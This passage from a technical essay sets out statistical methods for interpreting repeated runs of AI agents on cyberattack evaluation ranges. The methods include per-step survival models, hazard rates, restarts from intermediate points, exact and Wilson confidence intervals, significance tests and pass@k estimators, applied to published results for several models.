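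Evaluators could make the same check on the steps of a cyber range. But an agent that fails at the same step in every run may still have the skill to complete it. GPT-6 Astra's repeated failures on business tasks, for example, may have been avoidable mistakes.

### What carries over to cyber ranges

Results on cyberattack tests should also vary most across runs when the task is borderline for the model, because this follows from the variance formula for pass-or-fail results. The Last Ones was borderline for both Mythos Preview checkpoints and apparently out of reach for Claude Opus 4.6. More runs would therefore most improve the estimated completion rate of a model like Mythos Preview. For a model that always or never finishes, evaluators would learn more from a harder or easier range, respectively.

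Rank reversals plausibly carry over to cyber ranges too, but only when evaluators combine results from several ranges. On a single range, the model more likely to complete one run is also more likely to complete at least one of ten, and to complete all ten. The rankings can differ only when one model reliably completes some ranges and almost never completes others, while its rival has a moderate chance on all of them. Neither AISI nor Irregular has published the results needed to check for this.

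The exact rates do not apply to cyberattack tests. GPT-6 Astra used roughly 150,000 to 330,000 tokens per run on the business tasks, depending on the type of business, while AISI allows up to 100 million on The Last Ones. Longer attacks give an agent more chances to go wrong. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on workplace software, reports that results vary most on complex tasks involving several applications, where an early difference can affect more later decisions.

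But longer runs also give an agent more time to recover, and ranges are scored more leniently. An agent on a range gets full credit if it reaches the goal, even after many failed attempts, whereas one unwanted change to a record fails a Thinkingbox run unless the agent reverses it. These differences may partly explain why GPT-6.2 Astra finished Zero Energy in all 12 runs, even though its median run lasted more than 15 hours.

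A model's consistency can vary with the kind of work. GPT-6 Astra was close to all-or-nothing on the business and desktop tasks and dependable on Zero Energy, but had mixed results on some of Irregular's attack scenarios.

Differences in agent software add another uncertainty. AISI's agents use compaction on long runs, whereas Bjarnason and colleagues kept each run's full history in the model's context. Compaction could add variation that the software-repair experiments did not measure if it drops an important detail in some runs but not others.

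## Probability models of a long chain of steps

Partial and full completion can both be read from a single curve that shows, for each step of a range, the share of runs that got at least that far. The curve never rises from one step to the next. Its height at the last step is the full completion rate, and the sum of its heights at all the steps is the average number of steps completed. Statisticians call this a survival curve because the same kind of curve shows the share of patients still alive, or machines still working, at each age.

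In its first results on The Last Ones, Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 30% of runs and averaged about 22 steps per run. Many different curves for the share of runs that complete each step fit both results, and they imply different reasons for failure. Every step might carry a small, independent risk. The risk might build up with the length of the work, whatever the number of steps. One or two hard steps might stop most runs. Or an early choice or mistake might largely decide how a run ends.

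### Independent steps

In the simplest calculation, an agent passes every step with the same probability p, whatever happened before, and its run ends at the first failure. To finish a range of n steps it has to pass all of them:

P(full completion) = pⁿ

If an agent has the same probability p of completing each step it reaches, a 30% completion rate over 32 steps gives p = 0.30^(1/32), or about 96.3%. An agent with a 96.3% success rate at each step would therefore fail to finish about 70% of its runs.

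The average number of steps completed follows from the same assumption. The agent completes the first step with probability p, the first two with probability p², and so on, so the average is p + p² + … + p³². When p is 96.3%, the average is about 18 steps across all runs and about 12 across failed runs.

| Chance of passing each step | Full completion | Average steps, all runs | Average steps, failed runs |
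|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 8.7 | 7.9 |
| 96% | 27% | 17.5 | 12.1 |
| 96.3% | 30% | 18.3 | 12.4 |
| 98% | 52% | 23.3 | 13.8 |
| 99% | 72% | 27.2 | 14.6 |

A gain from 96% to 99% per step looks small, but it raises full completion from 27% to 72%, because the agent now fails a quarter as often at each step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the longest task an agent can finish with a given chance of success, s:

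number of steps = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a 50% chance of success, the formula gives a task length of 17 steps at 96% accuracy per step and 69 steps at 99%. Small improvements in accuracy on single steps can therefore greatly increase the length of task an agent can complete. Sinha and colleagues offer the formula only as an illustration, since it assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the agent never corrects a mistake.

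The formula does not fit the range results very well. It predicts an average of 18 steps for Mythos Preview overall and 12 for its failed runs, but the actual averages were 22 overall and about 18 for the seven failed runs. Whatever the value of p, the formula cannot predict an average above 15.5 for failed runs, because even when failures are very rare, they are about equally likely at each of the 32 steps. With only seven failed runs, though, luck could account for some of the gap. If p is 96.3%, seven failed runs would average this many steps or more about 6% of the time.

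The formula fits Claude Opus 4.6 less well. Its average of 16 steps implies a p of about 95.3% and a completion rate of about 22%, yet it finished none of its ten runs. An agent with that completion rate would fail ten times in a row about 9% of the time, so the failures alone could be bad luck. The formula has more trouble explaining how far the failed runs got. A p high enough for failed runs to average 16 steps makes ten failures unlikely, so whatever the value of p, ten failures averaging 16 steps or more would occur at most about 1% of the time.

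These results are stronger evidence against the assumption that all steps are equally likely to succeed than against the assumption that they are independent. If steps are independent but have different probabilities of success, the chance of finishing is still the product of those probabilities, and failed runs would get further if the harder steps came late in the chain. The UK and US testing agencies say that the later parts of The Last Ones are harder.

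Results on Cooling Tower are further evidence against the assumption that every step has the same chance of success. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs, which implies a p of about 98.4%. At that rate it should have completed all seven steps of Cooling Tower in about 89% of runs, but it did so in only three of ten. The gap is much too large to be chance, so a per-step probability estimated on one range cannot predict results on another.

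### Retries and recovery

An agent on a cyber range can usually retry after a failed command, so its first mistake does not end the run. For a range, p in the formula must therefore be the chance that the agent gets past a step before its budget runs out.

Being able to retry failed steps greatly raises an agent's chance of finishing. Suppose that each attempt at a step has a 60% chance of working. With one attempt per step, an agent would finish all 32 steps about once in 12 million runs. With up to four independent attempts, it would pass each step 97.4% of the time and finish 44% of its runs. With up to eight, it would finish 98%. An agent with a p of 96.3%, calculated from completion counts, could therefore be making frequent mistakes and correcting nearly all of them.

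Larger budgets raise real success rates more slowly than this, probably because retries are not independent. An agent that has misunderstood how a machine works can fail four times for the same reason. The steps also share one token budget. An agent that uses half its tokens on step 5 has fewer left for later steps, so its chance of passing step 30 depends on how many it used earlier. The formula therefore does not hold even if every step is equally difficult.

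Recovery also makes it harder to tell where a run failed. An agent may overlook something at step 10, continue to step 20, and then go back to look for it. If the budget runs out during that search, counting completed steps will put the failure at step 20 rather than step 10.

### A constant risk per hour of work

The number of steps in an attack depends on how evaluators divide it, so the time a person would need may be a better measure of its length. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) used human working time to reanalyse METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of work is the same however much of the task it has completed. A minute of work is the amount a person would do in one minute, however long the agent takes.

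With a constant hazard, success falls like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

P(success on a task of length t) = 2^(−t/h)

The half-life h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work cannot simply repeat itself to do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of doing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

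One rationale for the constant hazard is that longer tasks contain more subtasks, and an agent has to succeed at every one. This is the independent-steps calculation with time replacing the number of steps. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. Under his formula, the task length for 80% success is about 32% of the length for 50% success. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, METR had estimated 15 minutes for 80% success and 59 minutes for 50%, a ratio of about 25%.

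A constant hazard could explain why failed runs on The Last Ones got so far. The range takes a person about 20 hours, so a 30% completion rate implies a half-life of about 11.5 hours. Suppose, for illustration, that the first 16 steps take a person five hours and the last 16 take 15. Most failures would then come in the last 16 steps, and failed runs would average about 17 steps, close to the 18 that Mythos Preview achieved. To check this, an evaluator would need to know how long each step takes a person.

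The same half-life would also apply to GPT-5.5, which finished three of ten runs on The Last Ones in May, but it predicts the model's results on AISI's isolated tasks poorly. It implies success rates of about 62% on eight-hour tasks and 49% on 12-hour tasks, whereas GPT-5.5 solved five of the six tasks of that length on every attempt. Ord left open whether the constant hazard would hold outside METR's tasks.

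### Replies to the half-life proposal

Ord abandoned the constant hazard rate nine months later, after a new analysis of METR's data had fitted a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k, that sets how the hazard changes over time. The hazard is constant if k is 1, rises if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that k was significantly below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people. On this reading, the longer an agent has worked on a task without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute.

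This correction has a problem, which Ord had mentioned in a footnote to the original proposal. Different tasks may have different constant hazards, and averaging across them makes the hazard appear to fall over time. Suppose that half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and half have a half-life of ten hours. The average success rate is 72% on one-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant hazard, the success rate on ten-hour tasks would be under 4%, but in this mixture it is 25%. Almost all the successes on ten-hour tasks come from the easier kind, and the hazard stays constant throughout each task.

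Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any curve of the type METR fits is compatible with a hazard that rises within each task. If the curve is shallow enough, it is also compatible with a constant or falling hazard. Adding more tasks of different lengths would not show how the hazard changes within a task, because each task contributes only its final result at a single length.

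Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard is constant. If it is constant for every task, the chance that two runs both succeed on a task of length t equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task of length 2t, because the total risk is the same. If two successes at length t are more common than this, the hazard is rising. Zhao applied a version of this test to METR's runs and found no clear sign of a falling hazard. For several of the leading models, the results pointed to a rising one. In the newer of METR's two data releases, however, this finding disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks on which people had been timed.

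The test also depends on the assumption that the first part of a long task is exactly as hard as the same work given as a short task, which matters a great deal for cyber ranges. Zhao tested this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer feeds into the next. The open model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times each at lengths of 24 and 48 steps, with the first 24 steps identical. It got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. Another open model, gpt-oss-20b, had a larger drop, 31.5 percentage points, when chains grew from 48 steps to 96.

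Most of Qwen's drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. Those lists added only 144 tokens, far fewer than the history of an attack contains. The experiment used small models, a single kind of puzzle and no tools, so the size of the effect may differ in cyberattack tests. It still shows that evaluators cannot safely multiply success rates from isolated cyber tasks to predict success on a whole attack, since the same action may be harder inside a longer task.

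### One or two hard steps

A single hard step can produce results close to April's, even if chance plays no part in the others. If Mythos Preview always passed every step except step 18, which it passed in 30% of runs, it would complete those runs and average 21.5 steps overall. If Opus 4.6 always reached step 18 but never passed it, it would average 17 steps and complete no runs. AISI reported averages of 22 and 16 steps, respectively.

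The fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because the obstacle's position and each model's chance of passing it can be chosen to match the data. Two obstacles would fit equally well. For example, an agent that gets past one obstacle after step 11 in 60% of runs, and past another after step 27 in half of those runs, would also finish 30% of runs and average 22 steps.

Evidence for hard steps is stronger where evaluators know what stopped the agent. Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of Cooling Tower, and three OpenAI models failed the same two scenarios in every trial. AISI's report that GLM-5.2 stalled after step 11 of The Last Ones is weaker evidence because it describes the average of ten runs, some of which may have stopped earlier and others later.

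What an agent must improve to complete a test more often depends on whether its failures are spread across independent steps or concentrated in one hard step. To double its completion rate on The Last Ones from 30% to 60%, an agent facing 32 independent, equally hard steps would need to cut its failure rate on each from 3.7% to 1.6%. If one step caused all the failures, the agent would only need to become twice as likely to pass that step. A developer could achieve that by accident, for instance by training the model on a tool that happens to help with that step, and the gain might not extend to any other network.

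### Early mistakes with late effects

Runs of the same agent usually diverge early, so some may be in a better position than others well before any fails. Adding this difference to the model in its simplest form makes the fit to the range data worse. Suppose that 35% of runs start well and have a 99% chance of passing each step, while the other 65% start badly and have a 93% chance. The agent would finish about 32% of its runs, but its failed runs would average only 10 or 11 steps, because runs that start badly tend to stop early. Mythos Preview's failed runs averaged about 18 steps.

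The explanation works better if an early mistake can stop a run many steps later. If an agent overlooks a password at step 5 that it needs at step 18, the run can look normal for the 12 steps in between. If 70% of runs contained this mistake, they would all stop at step 18, and a count of steps would make that step look hard.

Mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or special knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models answered without writing out any reasoning first. Nearly all of them got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made no errors by turn 15 in less than half of its runs.

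Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which the independent-steps formula does not allow. To test whether longer histories alone caused this, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. The largest models stayed almost perfect when the history was fully correct but made more errors when it contained more errors, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. They suggest that this happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

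Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The leading models on AISI's ranges also reason before they act, so self-conditioning may not affect them. But the researchers found that the Qwen models did not refer back to their earlier answers in their reasoning. An agent attacking a network can't ignore its earlier conclusions, because it has to remember which machines it controls and which passwords work. If one of those conclusions is false, the agent will still make mistakes when it reasons carefully from it.

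Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They estimate that 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% on a shopping test and 48% on a text-based test of simulated household tasks. They based these estimates on their own reading of the annotations, and an agent may repeat a failed action simply because it has not found an alternative. Irregular describes a similar problem in cyber tests, where models often cannot repair errors caused by their own actions.

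Keeping less history helped in the addition task because the model saw fewer of its old mistakes. But the model needed only the latest total, while an agent on a range may need a detail from millions of tokens ago. AISI's compaction could help the agent if the summary drops a long series of failed commands that would otherwise mislead it. It could hurt if the summary presents a false conclusion as fact and leaves out the evidence against it.

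### Step-by-step survival curves

A completion count and an average cannot distinguish between these explanations, particularly with ten runs. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true completion rate from about 7% to 65%, which for 32 equal steps means a per-step success probability p from about 92% to 98.7%. More runs would narrow this range, but the count and the average would still not show where the failures happen.

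The step at which each run stops is much more informative. If all seven of Mythos Preview's failed runs stopped at the same step, evaluators could reject the assumption that steps are equal and independent, because with a 96.3% chance of passing each step, this would happen only about once in 200 million times. With the same chance per step, there is about a 95% probability that at least one of ten runs fails within the first eight steps, so if every run got well beyond step 8, that would count against equal steps.

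Some runs end because the budget runs out while the agent is still making progress, and evaluators should not treat these as failures at the step they had reached. The Kaplan–Meier curve, a standard method in survival analysis, handles such cases. At each step, the evaluator calculates what share of the runs still under observation pass, and the height of the curve is the product of these shares up to that step. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the method to agents in episodes of at most 20 steps. It measures when an agent first makes a claim that ends the episode, and treats agents that never do so as unfinished observations. On a cyber range, the event would be getting permanently stuck, which is harder to identify because an agent that has made no progress for 20 million tokens may still find a way through.

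A hard step would appear in the curve as a sudden drop, and steps of equal difficulty as a steady decline. An early mistake with a late effect would produce a drop in the same place as a hard step, so the two could not be told apart from the curve.

### Restarts from intermediate points

To separate those two, evaluators can start fresh runs partway through the attack and give the agent everything it should have by that point in a successful run, such as access to the right machines and the passwords it needs. The expected results below are for an agent that finishes 30% of full runs, with most of its failures just after step 17.

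| Explanation | Shape of the survival curve | Result of a clean restart after step 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, independent steps | Falls by the same proportion at each step | Finishes about 57% of runs |
| Constant hazard per hour | Falls fastest where steps take people longest | Depends on the human hours that remain |
| One hard step | Flat, then a sudden drop | Still finishes only about 30% |
| Early mistake with a late effect | May look the same as one hard step | Finishes nearly every run |

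Zhao's arithmetic experiment included a restart, in which the model received the correct value at step 24 and had to do only steps 25 to 48. Its failure rate returned to the level of a short task, so the model could do the later steps, and something about the long task had made them harder. But the restart shortened the lists, removed the model's earlier reasoning and guaranteed a correct starting value, so it could not show which of these changes had mattered.

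On a cyber range, evaluators could separate some of these causes by restarting a failed run in two ways from the same point, with the network in the same condition. The agent would keep its own history in one restart and get a short, accurate account of what it had achieved in the other. If it succeeded only with the accurate account, the likely cause would be a false belief or an overloaded history. If it failed in both but succeeded from a clean restart, the earlier run had probably missed something or damaged the network.

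Evaluators could also save a failed run at several points and launch ten continuations from each. If seven of the ten continuations from step 4 finished the range but only one of the ten from step 6 did, the decisive mistake would probably lie between those two steps, even if the original run did not stop until step 18. Evaluators would have to save the state of every machine on the network as well as the agent's history, because a continuation is a fair test only if it starts from exactly the same state as the original run at that point.

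## How to report results from a small number of runs

Published results usually give a count, such as three completions in ten runs, and few include the step where each run stopped. The count estimates the agent's completion rate, the share of runs it would finish if evaluators could repeat the test indefinitely. Many rates could produce the same count from ten runs, so a report should give the range of plausible rates too.

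### Exact intervals for completion counts

The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives such a range. It assumes that every run has the same chance of success and that no run affects another.

If an agent completes the test in three of ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true completion rate is about 7% to 65%. At a true rate of 7%, the agent would complete three or more of ten runs only about 2.5% of the time, and at 65% it would complete three or fewer only about 2.5% of the time.

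The calculation is simpler when every run has the same result. If an agent succeeds on each run with probability p, it fails ten times in a row with probability (1 − p)¹⁰, which is 2.5% when p is 31%. An result of 0 of 10 therefore gives an interval of 0 to 31%. Twelve successes in a row have probability p¹², which is 2.5% when p is 74%, so 12 of 12 gives an interval of 74% to 100%.

The 95% describes the method rather than any single interval. If evaluators calculated an interval this way for each of many tests, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate for their test.

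The intervals narrow slowly as evaluators add runs. Thirty completions in 100 runs would still give a fairly wide interval of 21% to 40%. At the advertised price of Claude Opus 4.6, 100 full-length runs on The Last Ones would cost about $8,500.

### Normal-approximation error bars

Many AI evaluations use a simpler formula. It estimates the standard error of a success rate p from n results, then adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors to get a 95% interval:

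standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommended it at a time when most question-and-answer benchmarks had no error bars. The paper's examples had between 164 and 9,622 questions, enough for the approximation to work reasonably well.

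The normal-approximation (Wald) confidence interval can fail badly with ten runs. If an agent succeeds in 0 of 10 runs, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has no width, which wrongly implies certainty that the agent can never succeed. The interval also has no width when the agent succeeds in 12 of 12 runs. For 1 success in 10 runs, the 95% interval runs from −9% to 29%, although a success rate cannot be negative.

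Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested the normal-approximation formula on simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 results. They had set the true success rates, so they could count how often each type of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 results, the formula's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either the Wilson interval, an approximation that works much better in small samples, or a Bayesian interval that initially treats every success rate as equally likely.

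The methods give these 95% intervals for four completion counts:

| Count | Exact | Wilson | Bayesian | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0–31% | 0–28% | 0–28% | 0–0% |
| 3 of 10 | 7–65% | 11–60% | 11–61% | 2–58% |
| 6 of 10 | 26–88% | 31–83% | 31–83% | 30–90% |
| 12 of 12 | 74–100% | 76–100% | 75–100% | 100–100% |

Bowyer and colleagues consider exact intervals wider than necessary. In ten runs of an agent with a true rate of 30%, the exact interval contains the true rate about 99% of the time, the Wilson interval 92% and the normal approximation 84%. This figure never falls below 95% for the exact interval, whatever the true rate, while for the Wilson interval it averages close to 95% but can be somewhat lower at particular rates. Evaluators who would rather overstate their uncertainty than understate it have good reason to use the exact interval, and the difference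 from Wilson is small.

Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation works for benchmarks with thousands of questions, so they disagree with Miller less than the argument over the formula suggests. They decline to name a minimum number of questions for using it safely, because that depends on the data, and they point out that the better methods are just as easy to use.

Evaluators should say which method they used to calculate their error bars. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* reports that most error bars in AI evaluations have no clear label, and that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers included any statistical test. An unlabelled bar could show one standard error in each direction, which would run from 16% to 44% for 3 successes in 10 runs. A reader who took that for a 95% interval would think the result much more precise than it is.

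### Comparing two completion counts

The first Mythos Preview checkpoint finished The Last Ones in three of ten runs, and the newer one in six of ten. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if both checkpoints were equally likely to finish.

The 20 runs produced nine completions. If the checkpoint made no difference, any nine of the 20 runs would be equally likely to be the successful ones. There are 167,960 ways to choose nine runs from 20, and in 31,060 of them (18%) the older checkpoint has three or fewer of the completions. An equally large gap in the other direction is just as likely, so the probability of a gap at least this large is 37% (p = 0.37). By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

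This result doesn't show that the checkpoints are equally good, because a test with ten runs of each can easily miss a real difference. If the true completion rates were 30% and 60%, Fisher's test would be significant only about one time in eight. Evaluators would need roughly 40 to 50 runs of each checkpoint to detect that difference 80% of the time. If one checkpoint completed three of its ten runs, the other would have to complete nine of ten for the difference to be significant.

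A Bayesian comparison is more useful here. If we treat every completion rate as equally likely before the test, the results imply about a 90% chance that the newer checkpoint has the higher rate. That is decent evidence of an improvement, but its size is very uncertain.

Bjarnason and colleagues recommend calculating, before a test begins, how many runs it needs. A single range needs far more runs than their 500-task benchmark, where the standard deviation of an agent's score between rounds was typically 1.5 percentage points. For an agent that finishes a single range 30% of the time, the standard deviation is about 46 points, because each run either succeeds or fails.

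Evaluators should compare completion rates with a significance test, not by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. UK AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while the most capable models they had tested completed it in six and seven. The exact intervals for one and seven completions overlap, at 0.3–45% and 35–93%, but Fisher's test gives p = 0.02. Comparing one completion with six gives p = 0.06. Kimi K3 also reached step 17 on average, while the strongest US models averaged 28.5 steps, which is further evidence that it was weaker.

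Comparing more models increases the chance of finding a false difference. Ten models form 45 pairs, so if all ten were equally good, a test with a 5% error rate would find about two false differences on average. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for these calculations, reanalysed a public comparison of several models. After correcting for the number of comparisons, it found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

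When two models attempt the same set of tasks, evaluators can compare them more precisely by averaging the difference between their scores on each task. Hard tasks tend to lower both scores, so much of the variation due to difficulty cancels out. This doesn't help on a single range, because one model's third run has no connection to the other model's third run.

### Intervals for the average number of steps

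The average number of steps also needs an interval, which can't be calculated from the completion count alone. Mythos Preview's April average was 22 steps. If all seven failed runs had stopped at the same point, the standard error would have been about 2.2 steps, and a conventional 95% interval would have run from about 17 to 27. The interval would be wider if the failed runs stopped at different points.

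That calculation is rough because the usual formula works poorly for ten results in two separate groups. It is better to publish the number of steps completed in each run. Ten numbers fit on one line, and readers can use them to calculate the statistics they need.

### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Evaluators can use the same ten runs to estimate the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts (pass@k) or every time (pass^k). *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* gives the standard estimators for an agent with s successes in n runs:

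pass@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(s, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The formulas give the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success, or only successes.

Ten runs can form 120 different groups of three. If the agent succeeded in three of the ten runs, 35 of these groups contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or 71%. Only one group contains all three successes, so pass^3 is 1/120, or 0.8%.

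A simpler method is to cube the success rate, which gives 0.3³ = 2.7% for pass^3. This is more than three times the other estimate because cubing allows the same run to count more than once. Picking one of the 10 runs at random three times, and putting it back each time, can produce 1,000 sequences. All three picks are successes in 27 of them, but 21 of those 27 count the same successful run two or three times.

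Cubing 30% would give the right answer if that were the agent's true success rate, but evaluators have only an estimate. If the true rate is 30%, the true pass^3 is 2.7%, but some sets of ten runs will have more than three successes and others fewer. One extra success raises the cubed estimate more than one fewer success lowers it, so the cubed estimates average about 4.7% over many such tests. The formula's estimates average 2.7%, which matches the true value, so the formula is an unbiased estimator.

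The same bias inflated Kimi-K3's published pass^20 on the 507 business tasks to 17.6%. With 20 runs per task, the unbiased estimate is the share of tasks that the model solved in all 20 runs, which was 13.4%.

An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. The exact interval for 3 successes in 10 runs is 7% to 65%. Applying the definitions to both ends of that interval gives a range of 19% to 96% for pass@3 and 0.03% to 28% for pass^3. Ten runs therefore provide very little information about whether such an agent could succeed three times in a row.

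The estimators also give misleadingly definite answers when k is close to n. With three successes in ten runs, any group of eight must include a success, so the estimate of pass@8 is 100%, even though eight new runs could still all fail. The estimators don't work when k is larger than n. To estimate pass@50 from ten runs, an evaluator has to calculate it from the uncertain success rate and assume that the runs are independent.

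For a benchmark with many tasks, evaluators should calculate pass@k or pass^k for each task and then average the results. Applying either formula to the overall success rate treats every task as equally hard.

### Repeated runs and new tasks

If an agent attempts 20 tasks 20 times each, the 400 results still cover only 20 tasks. More runs of each task give a better estimate of the agent's success rate on those tasks, but don't show how it would do on others.

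*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework* separates the two sources of uncertainty. For M tasks with N runs each, the variance of the average success rate is:

variance = τ² / M + q / (M × N)

The first term comes from the choice of tasks, where τ² is the variance in the agent's true success rate across tasks. The second comes from chance differences between runs of the same task, where q is the average of p(1 − p) across tasks. Adding runs per task reduces only the second term, while adding tasks reduces both.

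The paper illustrates this with simulated results from 20 tasks with 20 runs each. The average success rate was 48%. Treating all 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct standard error for generalizing to a wider population of tasks was 7.3 points. The corresponding 95% intervals are about 43% to 53% and about 34% to 63%. With more runs of the same 20 tasks, the incorrect standard error kept shrinking, while the correct one stayed close to 7 points.

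Miller had warned against pooling repeated answers in this way and described the same problem in benchmarks whose questions come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get several questions about it wrong. Accounting for this made the standard error about three times as large.

For cyber ranges, the choice of network could easily matter more than luck within runs. Suppose an agent's true completion rates on different networks average 50%, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and an evaluator can afford 30 runs:

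| Ranges | Runs on each | Standard error of the estimated average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 31 points |
| 3 | 10 | 19 points |
| 10 | 3 | 12 points |

Spreading the runs over ten networks gives by far the best estimate of the agent's general ability. But the ten networks have to be built, and building Zero Energy took five months. An evaluator with only one network can't estimate how much results vary between networks. The interval of 7% to 65% for Mythos Preview therefore applies only to The Last Ones.

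### Hierarchical bootstraps and models

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the existing results. AISI used a hierarchical bootstrap to calculate the error bars on its time horizons. For each new sample, it first drew tasks, with repeats allowed, and then drew runs from those tasks. The error bars therefore include the uncertainty from testing a limited number of tasks.

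A bootstrap that resamples only runs leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of problems. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals* reports that Anthropic has labelled some results "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". These error bars can be reasonable for a fixed set of problems, but they don't show how the model would do on different ones.

A bootstrap resamples the observed runs, so it cannot produce an outcome that none of them had. If an agent succeeds in 12 of 12 runs on a single range, every resample also contains 12 successes, and the interval has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow in small samples generally, so a bootstrap is a poor choice for ten runs on one range.

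A hierarchical statistical model estimates the success rate on each task and the variation between tasks together, so each task's estimate also uses results from the others. If an agent fails all three runs on one task but does well on similar tasks, the model will estimate a success rate somewhat above zero for that task. AISI developed a Bayesian framework of this type, HiBayES, because conventional methods do not account for uncertainty at every level of the data. However, these models need more assumptions. With only two or three ranges, the estimated variation between ranges would depend heavily on the evaluator's initial assumptions.

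### Official guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published NIST AI 800-3, a report on statistical models for AI evaluation, in February 2026. NIST's summary, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy include the uncertainty from the choice of questions. NIST asks evaluators to state which they are estimating and which assumptions they have made.

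NIST also recommends considering hierarchical models, which it calls generalized linear mixed models, and applied them to results from 22 language models. A group of models scored about 83% on average on two reasoning tasks, but this average hides a difference between the tasks. In one task, the models' results varied less across repeated attempts at the same question, but more from question to question, than in the other.

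NIST demonstrated these methods on question-and-answer benchmarks, which have far more questions than AISI has ranges. A separate draft, NIST AI 800-2, covers how to run automated benchmark evaluations and report the results, and was open for public comment until 31 March 2026 (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that accuracy alone is not enough and that evaluators should also measure reliability.

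NAAIMES (2026), an international best-practice document from July, does not cover interpreting results or evaluating agents. It says that many of its practices also apply to agents, but that agent reliability, scaffolding and test environment design raise further questions. For these, it refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 and other documents. Evaluators of cyber ranges therefore have sound general principles, but they have to adapt them to a test with one network and ten runs.

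### Bands and curves on charts

The band on AISI's charts runs from the lowest result to the highest, so adding runs can only widen it or leave it unchanged, whereas a confidence interval generally narrows. For an agent that finishes 5% of its runs, the top of the band would reach the final step in 23% of tests with five runs, 40% with ten and 54% with 15. With only ten runs, evaluators can draw each run as its own thin line instead.

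Evaluators can also correct a curve of averages when the number of runs changes partway along. Suppose 15 runs average 9 steps at 10 million tokens, and the evaluators continue only five of them. Those five happen to be ahead, averaging 11 steps, and they reach an average of 17 by 100 million tokens. A simple curve of averages jumps from 9 to 11 when the other ten runs end.

One correction is to add the five runs' gain of 6 steps to the average for all 15 runs, which gives a final average of 15 steps instead of 17. This is reasonable if the evaluators chose which runs to continue without looking at the results. If they continued the most promising runs, the gain is probably too high as well. The chart should mark where the number of runs changes and give the number on each side.

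### Lost runs and stopping rules

With one extra sentence, a report can give GPT-6 Astra's results on Zero Energy both with and without the interrupted run. Leaving that run out gives 11 successes in 11 runs, with an exact interval of 72% to 100%. Counting it as a failure gives 11 successes in 12, with an interval of 62% to almost 100%.

Before they see the results, evaluators should decide which faults justify excluding a run. Otherwise they may look harder for such faults when a run fails. They also need to check whether the agent caused the fault. If an agent fills a disk and crashes the network it is attacking, its score should reflect that mistake.

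When several runs are missing, the report can give the lowest and highest possible success rates. Suppose an agent succeeds in six runs and fails in two, and faults end another four. Its success rate is 75% if the evaluators leave out those four, 50% if they count them as failures and 83% if they count them as successes.

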